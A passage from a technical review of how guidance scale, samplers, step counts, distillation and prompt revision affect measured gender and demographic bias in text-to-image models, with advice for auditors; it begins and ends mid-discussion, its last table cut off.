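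### Why male-majority jobs shift more

Kim and colleagues also compared the lowest and highest scales against published US workforce figures for 25 occupations, using four prompt wordings for each. On FLUX.2, higher guidance made the real-world majority gender more common in the images in 50 of 52 male-majority cases (96.2%), but in only 19 of 48 female-majority cases (39.6%). Where it did, the average increase was 18.2 points for men and 13.1 for women. Stable Diffusion 3 showed a much smaller difference, with increases in 75.0% of male-majority cases and 70.8% of female-majority cases. Some of the workforce majorities are slim, such as scientists at 50.6% male and photographers at 50.7% female.

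The proposed explanation is that the null prompt leans female. According to the target formula, guidance leaves the share of women unchanged if that share is the same with and without the prompt, and lowers it further if it is already lower with the prompt. On FLUX.2, guidance made no difference at about 63% women, so prompts below that level tended to shift toward men, including some that began with a female majority. For example, if 63% of the people are women without a prompt and 55% are women with the prompt at w = 1, the target share at w = 5 is 24.5%.

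They tested this by moving the null prompt toward "male". The point of no change fell from 63% to 50% on FLUX.2 and from 61% to 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. The difference in how strongly guidance amplified the two genders also fell, from 8.2 to 4.7 points on FLUX.2 and from 3.8 to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3. This is fairly convincing, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect shrank, though more than half of the difference remained on FLUX.2. They can't say why the null prompt leans female, because neither developer has published its training data, but they suggest the developers may have rebalanced gender during training. If so, a correction that looks good without guidance made the results more male at the scales people use.

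Two models can therefore give similar results at w = 1 and different results at their default guidance scales, even if neither has a stronger association between lawyers and men. The difference may come from the people each model draws without a prompt.

### A verdict over a set of scales

A regulator may want a yes-or-no answer instead of a curve. Rahman and colleagues propose a test based on the worst result over K scales chosen in advance. The auditor picks a reference share for the prompt, measures the distance from it at every scale and keeps the largest distance, Φ. They work with the average of a classifier's score between 0 and 1, but a group share fits the same formula. With N images per scale, the interval for Φ at confidence level 1 − α is:

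Φ ± √( ln(2K/α) / 2N ), with the lower end no less than zero

With five scales at 95% confidence, the margin is about 16 percentage points for 100 images per scale and 5 points for 1,000.

The auditor also sets a tolerance in advance, say 10 points. The verdict is "supported" if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, "violated" if the whole interval lies above it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With 100 images per scale, a model can't pass this test, because the upper end of the interval is at least 16 points even if every measured share equals the reference. With 1,000 images per scale, it passes if the worst measured gap is at most about 4.9 points. A model with a measured gap of 8 points would need about 6,600 images per scale to pass.

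The margin is this wide because the formula has to work for any distribution of scores. When each picture is counted as either a woman or a man, an auditor can use five Wilson intervals, each at 99% confidence, which together give at least roughly 95% confidence. With 100 images, these intervals extend about 12 points either way at a share of 50% and about 6 points at 5%. Going from five scales to ten, with 1,000 images each, doubles the number of images but widens Rahman and colleagues' margin only from 5.1 to 5.5 points. Neither method accounts for labelling errors or scales outside the chosen set.

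### A cheaper surrogate model

To save computing time, Rahman and colleagues trained a small network to use in place of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They decoded the unfinished picture at each of 50 denoising steps and used CLIP to score how masculine the person looked. The network learned how this score changes from step to step at a given guidance scale. It then produced each final score without making a picture, in 0.26 seconds instead of 5.04.

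They trained it on 800 seeds at six guidance scales, then tested it on 200 other seeds at eight scales not used in training, for three prompts about a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist. In 18 of the 24 prompt-scale combinations, its distribution of scores was as close to Stable Diffusion's as could be expected from random variation between samples. Of the six combinations that failed, three were for the librarian and three for the scientist. The largest discrepancy was 0.093 on the 0-to-1 scale, for the scientist at w = 20.

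They then generated 1,000 surrogate scores for each scale and applied the test with a tolerance of 0.10, this time at 90% confidence.

| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | Verdict | StayFair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | Violated | 0.162 to 0.263 | Violated |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | Violated | 0.338 to 0.439 | Violated |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | Inconclusive | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

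These intervals account for the limited number of surrogate scores but not for errors in the surrogate itself. The average score can be off by as much as the discrepancy between the distributions, so an error of 0.093 would be nearly as large as the tolerance. With ordinary guidance, the lawyer and librarian verdicts are safe because their intervals lie far above 0.10. A "supported" verdict would be harder to trust, and before giving one, an auditor should widen the interval at both ends by the largest discrepancy found in validation.

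The saving also depends on how often the auditor reuses the surrogate. Training and checking the surrogate took 6,000 full runs of Stable Diffusion per prompt, not counting the extra runs at unseen scales. A direct audit of one prompt at five scales, with 1,000 images at each, takes 5,000. The surrogate starts to save runs when the auditor wants many more scales or much larger samples for the same prompt.

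Rahman and colleagues intend the provider to generate the evidence, so that the auditor doesn't have to run the model. The provider would have to hand over the intermediate states from each run, with the prompts, seeds, guidance scales and sampler configuration, and proof of which model produced them. The auditor would check that this material followed the agreed procedure, train the surrogate independently and test it on runs held back from training. OpenAI and Google publish nothing of this kind for their image services. A provider willing to share intermediate states could more easily let an auditor set the guidance scale directly, and doing so would also make it harder for the provider to submit evidence from a different model.

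### Defaults, matching or a sweep

There are three practical ways to handle guidance when comparing two models. The simplest is to leave each model at its default scale. This compares the products as users get them, but it doesn't isolate differences in the weights, because the developers may have chosen different defaults for models whose bias changes with guidance in similar ways.

The second is to match the models on something guidance is supposed to improve, such as how well pictures fit their prompts. An auditor could generate pictures at several scales, score their fit, and choose the scale at which each model reaches the same score. Suppose model A scores 27.8 at w = 4, and model B scores 27.6 at w = 2 and 28.0 at w = 4. The auditor would run A at 4 and B at about 3. This is better justified than running both at 4, because it compares the models when they are about equally useful.

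The choice of scorer then affects which scales match. Averaged over the scales that Kim and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher than Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP's measure of prompt fit (27.61 against 27.36) but lower on PickScore, a measure trained on people's preferences (19.99 against 20.29). An auditor could therefore have to raise a model's scale to match on one measure but lower it to match on the other. A scorer may also give images of male lawyers higher scores than images of female ones for the prompt "a lawyer", in which case matching would partly remove the skew that the auditor wants to measure. Using prompts without people, such as "a red bicycle against a wall", avoids this problem. Some models may never reach the same score at any scale.

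The third is to sweep the scale in both models and report the whole curve. The share of women in two models might look like this invented example:

| Guidance scale (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 3 | 31% | 30% |
| 5 | 27% | 22% |
| 7 | 25% | 18% |

Model B draws more women without guidance and fewer at high scales. Comparisons at w = 1 and w = 7 would therefore give opposite rankings, and both would be correct. If one curve lies above the other throughout by more than the margin of error, the auditor can say that the ranking doesn't depend on guidance within the tested range.

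A sweep is the best choice when both models are open. The auditor should place more points at the low end, where Kim and colleagues found most of the change in their digit experiment, and mark each developer's default on the curve. For ordinary models, w = 1 is worth including even though hardly anyone uses it, because "no added guidance" is the only setting that means the same thing in both models. The pictures will be worse at that scale, so the auditor should check more of their labels by hand. The auditor should keep everything else fixed, including the step count, which Roos and colleagues found also changes the share. Reusing seeds across scales gives more precise estimates of the differences along each curve.

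The main drawback is the time this takes. Generating 1,000 images at each of five scales in two models means 10,000 images per occupation, which would take about 14 hours at the speed Rahman and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5. An auditor with less time could test all five scales on a few occupations with very different shares of women and run the rest at each model's default scale.

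### When a service hides its scale

When the other system is a closed service, an auditor can still sweep the open model's guidance scale and check whether its share ever reaches the service's. A match on this prompt is weak evidence that the two systems have similar weights, because the service may combine a strong skew in its weights with low guidance, or a weaker skew with high guidance.

An auditor also cannot reliably work out the hidden scale from the pictures. Hugging Face warns that high values can produce oversaturated images, but vivid colours can also come from training the model to favour them, and a provider can rescale the guided prediction to prevent overexposure. The service may have guidance built in through distillation, or generate its pictures token by token with a different form of guidance.

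If an interface accepts a guidance scale but doesn't publish its default, as Google's documentation describes for Imagen 4 on Vertex AI, an auditor can try to find the default by testing. The auditor can turn off the watermark and prompt revision, so that a seed repeats exactly, and send one request without a guidance value. Repeating the request with the same seed and explicit values of 1, 2, 3 and so on should reproduce the first picture exactly when the value equals the default. If no whole number works, the auditor can try finer steps around the closest match.

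## Handling samplers, step counts and fast versions

An auditor can't use this kind of matching to find Imagen's sampler or step count, because the interface has no field for either. With an open model, the auditor chooses both. The network's predictions define a path from noise to image, but a sampler only approximates that path, so changing the sampler or step count can produce an image of a different person.

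### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

DDIM, a common sampler, has a noise parameter, η (eta), that sets how much fresh noise it adds. At each step it combines the estimated finished picture, x̂₀, with the predicted noise, ε̂, to make a slightly cleaner mixture. *Local Patches Meet Global Context* (2025) gives the formula:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε̂ + σₜ · ε

σₜ = η · √[(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱₜ)] · √(1 − ᾱₜ / ᾱₜ₋₁)

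Here ε is fresh noise and σₜ is its weight. Suppose ᾱ rises from 0.36 to 0.64 in one step. With η = 0, the new mixture is 0.8 of the estimated picture plus 0.6 of the predicted noise, and the sampler is deterministic. With η = 1, it is 0.8 of the picture, about 0.34 of the predicted noise and about 0.50 of fresh noise. The total noise is the same in both cases, since the squared weights of independent noises add. A trained network works with any value of η, as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, so an auditor can change η without retraining.

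Pairing runs by seed works best at η = 0, when the sampler adds no fresh noise after the start. If it does add noise, a 50-step run draws more random numbers than a 20-step run, so the two share their starting noise but not all of the later noise.

Samplers are methods for solving a differential equation (*Generative AI Meets 6G and Beyond*, 2025). The equation gives a direction at every point along a curved path, and the sampler approximates the path with short straight steps. Euler's method calls the network once per step and moves in the direction it gives. Heun's method takes a trial step, calls the network again at the far end and averages the two directions, so 25 Heun steps take about as much computation as 50 Euler steps. DPM-Solver solves one part of the equation exactly and approximates only the part that depends on the network.

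More steps divide the sampling path into shorter pieces, which reduces the error by an amount that depends on the method. According to the error bounds in *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025), doubling the number of steps cuts the error to half its size with Euler, a quarter with Heun, and about 70% with Euler–Maruyama, a simple stochastic sampler. Two auditors who both report "50 steps" but use different samplers may therefore have followed the path with very different accuracy.

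*Stochstic Sampling for Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes deterministic samplers as fast but soon reaching a limit in quality, while stochastic samplers keep improving with more steps. The usual explanation is that fresh noise partly removes earlier errors, which a deterministic sampler carries into the finished image. *Low-Dimensional Adaptation of Rectified Flow* (2026) shows that flow-matching models can also run with a stochastic sampler.

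The choice of sampler can change what a picture contains. In *Forward-Value Discretization* (2026), two stochastic samplers produced clearly recognisable cats for a prompt that included a cat and a suitcase, while DDIM and a version of DPM-Solver mostly produced the suitcase. The comparison covers only a few pictures and doesn't involve gender, but it makes it plausible that a sampler could also change who appears.

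### The experiments on step count and added noise

Besides reporting the change in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of lawyers, Roos and colleagues trained small models on pictures with a known bias, so they could compare each model's output with its training data. In one set, each handwritten digit had its own colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, in a chosen fraction of the pictures. In another, 95% of the faces labelled "young" were women and 95% of those labelled "old" were men. The researchers then measured how many generated pictures matched the association.

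With a stochastic sampler, the share of matching pictures from both kinds of model was lower than in the training data at low step counts and higher at high ones. In one series of digits, changing only the step count moved this share from 46% to 74%, although the digits looked about equally good at all but the lowest count.

When the sampler added no noise, the step count made almost no difference in the digit models. Adding more noise raised the matching share. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the randomness to produce more of the rare pictures. They suggest that most routes lead to a picture of the common kind, so a random jump between routes is more likely to lead to one.

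The timing of the noise mattered too. Generation starts at a noise level of 80 and ends at 0, and noise added above 40 or below 5 barely changed the colours. Above 40 the colours probably weren't determined yet, and below 5 the model was only refining details. A person could guess many of the final colours at a level of about 15. Roos and colleagues warn that this may be specific to coloured digits, and gender in a portrait may well be determined at a different noise level.

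Guidance generally raised the matching share, from below the training share at low scales to above it at high ones. The model with ten digits was an exception: its assigned colour for 9 was grey, and the grey nines disappeared at a very high guidance scale. Grey is close to the average of all the colours, and guidance pushes pictures away from the average, so it can weaken an association with something average.

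The researchers ran Stable Diffusion with DDIM at ten step counts from 6 to 250. As the number of steps rose, the share of women among the lawyers fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. It was about 2% at 50 steps, so most of the fall happened within the range people ordinarily use. HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences, levelled off much earlier. A developer who picked the lowest step count that gave good pictures would therefore get somewhat more female lawyers than one who picked a very high count.

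The same trend appeared at η = 0, 0.3 and 0.7. This differs from the digit models, where the step count mattered only with added noise. Roos and colleagues propose that large early errors push a picture off its sampling path and that later steps correct it into something plausible, sometimes of a rare kind. That could explain the trend in Stable Diffusion, but few-step deterministic runs of the digit models also contain such errors and their shares hardly changed, so the cause is still unclear.

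Labelling errors are another possible explanation. Suppose the true share of women was 1.3% at every step count. If LLaVA, the model that labelled the portraits, mislabelled about 4% of the men as women in the rougher six-step pictures, the measured share would be 5.1%. The researchers checked that gender labels for the training faces stayed reliable when they added noise to the pictures. That makes this explanation less likely, but noise differs from the flaws of a six-step picture. Inspecting the roughly 300 six-step portraits that LLaVA labelled as women could settle the matter.

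The face filter complicates comparisons between noise settings. Roos and colleagues kept a portrait only if the detector found exactly one face, with more than 95% confidence and at least 10 pixels from every edge. At 20 steps they kept 6,045 portraits with η = 0 but only 3,212 with η = 0.7. At 25 steps they kept 5,422 and 5,387. They attribute differences of this kind to the filter, but it would be odd for the filter to cause such a large gap at 20 steps and almost none at 25. Without the number of portraits generated, a reader can't tell how many the filter removed.

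The lawyer result also comes from one prompt, one occupation and an older model that makes 512 by 512 pixel images. Roos and colleagues don't give the guidance scale for it, and they mostly varied one setting at a time, so they may have missed combinations that matter. The 3.8-point range was measured on this model and prompt, and other models could have a much larger or smaller one.

### Which settings show what a model learned

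Roos and colleagues argue that a very large step count shows what the model learned, because the sampler then follows the equation almost exactly. On this view, Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned to draw about one lawyer in 77 as a woman, and the larger shares of women at low step counts come from numerical error.

More steps remove the error that comes from step size but not the errors in the network's predictions, which *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* treats as a separate term. With perfect predictions, deterministic and stochastic samplers would produce the same distribution in the limit of infinitely many steps. Real networks aren't perfect, and *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that deterministic samplers can produce results that bunch too closely together.

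The digit experiments provide the best evidence that the same network can produce different matching shares depending on whether the sampler adds noise. Without added noise, the matching share stayed about the same from 10 to 140 steps. With added noise, it rose with the step count. The two shares still differed at 140 steps.

Guidance also changes the distribution being sampled, so even a sampler with no numerical error wouldn't reproduce the distribution the model learned. The guidance scale for the lawyer portraits is unknown, so guidance could have had a large effect on the 1.3% figure.

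An audit of a product should use the settings people use, so an app that runs 20 steps should be judged at 20 steps. Testing only at those settings doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether new training pictures reduced a skew, because the results of a short run combine the effect of training with the sampler's error.

That researcher can set w = 1 and, for both a deterministic sampler and a stochastic one, keep doubling the number of steps until the share changes by less than the margin of error. If both samplers settle at the same share, the researcher can reasonably call that the learned share. Otherwise, the researcher should report both shares.

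### What distillation changes

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, describe the training methods behind four fast, distilled versions of SDXL. SDXL-Lightning builds on a method that repeatedly trains a fast model to match a slower one, its teacher, in half as many steps. SDXL-Turbo, which needs one to four steps, learns partly from a second network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. LCM, which needs four to eight, learns to give consistent results from different noise levels. DMD2 learns to match the overall distribution of the teacher's pictures.

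Replacing a full model with a fast one changes both the training and the sampling. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) list the settings for 14 such pairs. They ran SDXL for 30 steps at a guidance scale of 5, and SDXL-Turbo for 4 steps without added guidance. For Flux, they compared Schnell with FLUX.1-dev, a "full" model that was itself distilled to build in guidance.

There is good reason to expect some fast models to lose rare kinds of picture. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* that the training objective behind DMD2 penalises the student for pictures that the teacher would rarely draw, but not for leaving out pictures that the teacher does draw. If 5% of the lawyers the teacher draws are women, a student that draws no women as lawyers may be penalised very little.

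Measurements of general diversity all show that fast versions produce less varied pictures. The researchers gave each model one prompt with many seeds and used a separate network, DreamSim or DINOv3, to score how different the pictures were.

| Full model | Prompts | Scoring network | Full model | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Average of five | DreamSim | 0.337 | 0.264 |
| SDXL | "Person" only | DreamSim | 0.484 | 0.347 |
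| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Average of 100 | DINOv3 | 0.269 | 0.214 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Average of 100 | DINOv3 | 0.283 | 0.236 |

Both teams trace much of the loss of diversity to the first step. Gandikota and Bau found that a fast model settles the composition in its first step, while SDXL takes about 30% of its steps to do so. When Tang and colleagues replaced the first of the fast version's four steps with the full Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312, higher than the full model's own score.

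These scores don't measure which groups of people appear in the images. A model that drew only men, in many different offices, could score higher than one that drew men and women in front of the same grey wall.

Few studies have measured gender and race before and after distillation. Yin and colleagues compared SDXL with three fast versions on 32 occupations, using 64 seeds for each. They report a gender-bias amplification score, where zero means no change from SDXL, but don't give its formula, so readers can't convert it into a share of women. For skin tone, they report total variation distance from SDXL, minus the distance expected by chance.

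*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with population and workforce statistics for sex, race and age. A higher score on its benchmark means less bias, and SDXL scored 89.32. The formula keeps scores between 50 and 100, so a difference of three or four points is larger than it looks.

| Fast version of SDXL | Gender-bias amplification (95% interval) | Skin-tone shift (95% interval) | BiasIG score |
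|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 0.070 (0.035 to 0.113) | 0.111 (0.072 to 0.152) | 87.81 |
| LCM | 0.001 (−0.030 to 0.036) | 0.038 (0.008 to 0.069) | 86.87 |
| Lightning | 0.001 (−0.031 to 0.039) | 0.016 (−0.008 to 0.040) | 85.76 |

The two studies rank the fast versions in nearly opposite order. Turbo differed most from SDXL but scored best of the three in BiasIG, while Lightning barely differed from SDXL and scored worst. This may be partly because BiasIG compares models with census figures, while the other study compares them with SDXL. A model can differ from SDXL without being further from the census. BiasIG also includes age, which the other study doesn't.

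Luo and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies bias, and all three of their scores point that way. But they generated only eight pictures per prompt and don't report confidence intervals, step counts or guidance scales. Yin and colleagues found clear amplification of gender bias in only one of the three SDXL versions, and a small reduction in an LCM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (−0.026, with an interval from −0.048 to −0.003). So fast versions can change who appears in the pictures, but nobody has shown that they all do so in the same direction. Neither study measured gender or race in Flux Schnell or in any fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.

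Yin and colleagues have much more data on the colours of objects such as cars and umbrellas, which they used to try to separate some of the causes. Turbo's distance from SDXL was about the same at one, two and four steps (0.313, 0.297 and 0.309), and it stayed large when they matched the resolution. This suggests that the cause was Turbo's training rather than its step count. DMD2's colours, unlike Turbo's, shifted in nearly the same direction as SDXL's did under stronger guidance, by about as much as a scale of 15 would produce. An auditor could repeat these checks with occupations by counting the images that show women.

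### What to record, run and report

An auditor should record the exact sampler, because samplers with similar names can behave differently. In much of the software for open models, "Euler" adds no noise during sampling, while "Euler a" (for "ancestral") adds some at each step. For DDIM, the auditor should also record η. For any sampler, the record should include the number of steps and how the software spaces them, since two 20-step runs can use different noise levels.

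An audit should also record numerical precision. Many people run large models with 16-bit numbers, or compress the weights further to save memory, and the rounding can change individual pictures. None of the studies above isolates the effect of rounding on the share of women, so an auditor who uses a compressed version can't assume it is zero. Resolution also matters, at least because it changes the starting noise.

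The first run should use the developer's recommended settings, and the second should change one of them. For an ordinary model, the most useful change is to double the number of steps and keep the same seeds. If there is time for a third run, the auditor can switch from a deterministic sampler to a stochastic one.

Distilled models offer a narrower choice of step counts. Turbo can run at one, two or four steps, but Lightning comes in separate versions for different step counts, so changing the count properly also means changing the weights. If the full model is public, the auditor should also run it at its own recommended settings. The auditor should describe any difference in results as the effect of replacing one model with the other, rather than of distillation alone, because guidance, steps and perhaps resolution also change.

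If the face filter removes a different fraction of the pictures at each step count, it may be causing part of the difference in measured bias, so the auditor should report that fraction for every run.

Suppose an open model draws 220 women in 1,000 pictures of lawyers at its recommended 28 steps, and 195 with the same seeds at 56 steps. If 60 seeds changed from a woman to a man and 35 changed the other way, the share of women falls by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 4.4. The auditor should report both shares and the difference. If a second model draws women 25% of the time at its own recommended settings, the gap between the models is three points, and a different step count could account for most of it.

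## Detecting and separating prompt revision

An auditor can see how much an open model's sampler matters by doubling the step count, but often can't undo a closed service's changes to the prompt. If the auditor sends "a photo of a lawyer" to both systems, the open model receives those five words, while the service's image model may receive a paragraph that specifies a gender, an ethnicity and an office.

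Two systems with identical weights can then produce different shares of women. Suppose both show women in 20% of pictures when the prompt leaves gender open, and both follow any gender the prompt names. If the service's reviser adds "woman" to 40% of requests, "man" to another 40% and no gender to the rest, its share of women is 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 44%. The open model's share is still 20%.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that revises prompts openly. A language model looks up the demographic make-up of an occupation, writes prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian" in matching proportions, and saves every prompt with its percentages and sources. As long as the image model follows the added words, the language model determines the group shares in the images.

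Different revisers can have very different effects on the same image model. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested 14 job prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, with four images for each. With the original wording, 12 of the 14 sets contained no women or no men. After rewriting, seven sets still lacked the under-represented gender with Llama as the reviser, compared with two for Mistral, one for ChatGPT and none for Claude. Four images per prompt is very few, but chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 12 to none with Claude. The language models were asked to reduce bias, so the experiment shows what a reviser can do when given that task, but not how OpenAI's or Google's revisers behave.

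### From DALL·E 2 to Gemini

In July 2022, OpenAI began applying a technique "at the system level" when a DALL·E 2 prompt about a person, such as "firefighter", gave no race or gender, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. Users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. An auditor can infer little from that ratio about each group's share of the images, since the share of users who said this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

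OpenAI didn't explain the technique. According to NBC News' *No quick fix*, users suspected that the company was adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts at random without telling them.

Researchers who tested DALL·E 2 after that date had to test the technique along with the model. In October 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi generated 24 portraits of "a person" with each of DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for *A Friendly Face* (2023). DALL·E 2 tended to draw men, while the other two tended to draw women. All three mostly drew people with lighter skin, DALL·E 2 somewhat less so. The researchers knew about OpenAI's change but couldn't turn it off, so they couldn't tell whether the difference in skin tone came from DALL·E 2's weights.

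With DALL·E 3, OpenAI began returning the revised prompt to programmers, so auditors could read what the revision had added. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, sent the prompt "A Doctor". One revised version included the sentence "They are South Asian in descent and a woman by gender", and also described a white coat, a bun and a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added a request not to modify the prompt in any way, OpenAI's reviser still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s.

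In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate people after an outcry over pictures that showed Black men as Nazis. The pictures alone couldn't show whether the cause was Gemini's weights or an instruction that Google had added to users' prompts. But Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* that adding a few words to a prompt is enough to produce errors of this kind with DALL·E 3. They asked for pictures of people in real historical events, such as the founding of the United States, and scored how accurately the pictures reflected which racial groups had taken part. The score fell from 64.9% to 56.6% when they added a phrase asking for diverse racial groups.

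### A service that drew mostly female surgeons

Hammad and Sowah compared DALL·E 3 with two open models, Stable Cascade and SDXL, and with Meta's Emu, which they accessed through WhatsApp. They generated 50 images for each of 30 prompts with each system and labelled gender by hand. DALL·E 3's images showed more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts.

| Prompt | Women, Stable Cascade | Women, SDXL | Women, Emu | Women, DALL·E 3 |
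|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0% | 0% | 2% | 78% |
| Surgeon | 0% | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| Scientist | 0% | 4% | 32% | 76% |

They attribute DALL·E 3's results to prompt revision. That is probably right, but they didn't test it, and a change in the training data could also have contributed. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company loosened some broad filters on its training pictures, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. This change alone is unlikely to have produced 82% female surgeons. Counting how many of the 50 revised surgeon prompts named a woman would have helped considerably to settle the question.

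*A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024), another study of DALL·E 3, found a male majority, with 751 men and 123 women in 1,016 pictures and the rest unclear. Women made up 14% of those with a clear gender, compared with about 1% for SDXL. The prompts were different, and OpenAI could have changed the reviser between the two studies. Without the revised prompts from both, nobody can say which of these explains the disagreement.

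The Emu pictures suggest that a service can also add information about the user. When Hammad and Sowah used a phone with a Pakistani number to request pictures of a politician, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. With a Ghanaian number, they got Ghanaian flags. They had reset the phones and WhatsApp accounts beforehand, so the country code is the most likely source, although Meta hasn't confirmed this.

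### What revision adds when a prompt names a place

Urman and colleagues have done the most thorough study of revised prompts so far. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", covering 14 topics from housing to policing. Each prompt had one English version without a place and 31 versions that combined a language and a place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages, to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5.

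Their first measure, markedness, is how much the revised prompt changes when the original names a place. A language model turns the revised prompts with and without the place name into lists of numbers, and the score is one minus the cosine similarity of the lists, so identical texts score 0. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the service, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, up to 0.47 in DALL·E 3. Part of every score comes from random variation in the revisions.

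The second measure, flattening, is high when a reviser uses the same few words for a place whatever the topic. It is the average of two shares, the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place and the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Finland scored 0.55 in GPT Image with Swedish prompts, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every service and language. For these places, at least one of the ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts.

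The researchers then read the distinctive words to see whether they were stereotypes. The words for Switzerland included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue", and those for Egypt included "pyramid" and "sphinx". GPT Image revised "a lawyer in Finland" to place the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings with a Finnish flag motif.

Some of Urman and colleagues' examples show that prompt revision can determine who appears in an image, though the study didn't measure group shares. Imagen's reviser turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach. DALL·E 3's reviser turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of other ethnicities. An open model given only "a family" would have to fill in these details from its weights.

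To test whether prompt revision caused the stereotypes in the pictures, the researchers ran the original prompts and GPT Image's revised versions through two open models, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, keeping all other generation parameters the same. They used about 270 prompts for each of four English-speaking places. A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers calculated markedness from the descriptions. The table shows the median scores.

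| Place | Flux-2-Dev, original | Flux-2-Dev, revised | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.583 | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.707 |
| India | 0.692 | 0.743 | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| United Kingdom | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.647 | 0.708 |
| United States | 0.529 | 0.627 | 0.601 | 0.647 |

The scores rose in all eight comparisons, and only the rise for India in SDXL Lightning was small enough to be due to chance. For the United Kingdom, the share of descriptions of Flux-2-Dev's pictures that included "jack" (as in Union Jack) rose from 11.7% with the original prompts to 39.8% with the revised ones. For Australia, the share that included "desert" rose from 0% to 14.3%. India was a partial exception because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even without revision, but the revised prompts still added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

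Flattening also rose in every comparison, but only the direction of that result is usable, because several scores in this part of the study are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two fractions.

This is strong evidence that revised text can add stereotypes to pictures, because each comparison used the same model weights, but it covers only one reviser and four places. The researchers did a smaller test with Switzerland to separate the effect of revision from that of writing the prompt in another language. In SDXL Lightning, the median distance from the plain English pictures was 0.78 for revision alone and 0.85 to 0.89 for revision and language together. In Flux-2-Dev, the corresponding distances were 0.69 and 0.71 to 0.75. Revision therefore mattered outside the English-speaking places too. These distances can't be split cleanly into percentages due to revision and language,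 because even two pictures from the same prompt would get somewhat different descriptions.

It is hard to reach the same conclusion without a rerun, as Alsudais (2025) shows in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*. Alsudais asked DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. People wore traditional clothes in 31% of DALL·E 3's pictures and 26% of Gemini's. DALL·E 3's revised prompts contained the word "traditional" for 50.3% of the pictures with traditional clothes and 16.6% of the others.

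The activity could explain much of what looks like a strong effect of revision. The word "traditional" appeared in 88% of the revised prompts about cooking and only 1% of those about working from home, and cooking accounted for nearly two thirds of its uses. Cooking also had one of the highest rates of traditional clothes. But "traditional" may describe the food instead, and a simple word count can't tell the two uses apart. In one revised prompt, a Saudi couple wore traditional attire and prepared a traditional dish. Gemini's interface returned no revised prompts, so its similar rate of traditional clothes could come from a hidden reviser or from the model's weights.

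### Open models with instructions built in

An auditor who runs an open model locally may still be using a language model to process the prompt. Many newer open models use a language model in place of the older kind of text encoder, and it reads the user's prompt together with a default instruction called a system prompt. In SANA 1.5, for example, the instruction is to produce an enhanced prompt with details of colours, shapes, sizes and textures.

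In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested four open models of this kind (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) and four with older encoders. They generated ten images with fixed seeds for each of 1,024 prompts, which ranged from plain occupations to long descriptions. A vision-language model labelled the images for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The bias score runs from 0 (an even mix of groups) to 1 and excludes any attribute the prompt specifies.

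The models with language models scored higher on average. The size of the difference depends on the judge and on how the researchers grouped ages, as the scores for six of the models show.

| Model | Text encoder | InternVL3 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Three adult age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Older kind | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Older kind | 0.806 | 0.748 | 0.699 |
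| FLUX.1-dev | Older kind | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Older kind | 0.842 | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| SANA 1.5 | Language model | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.685 |
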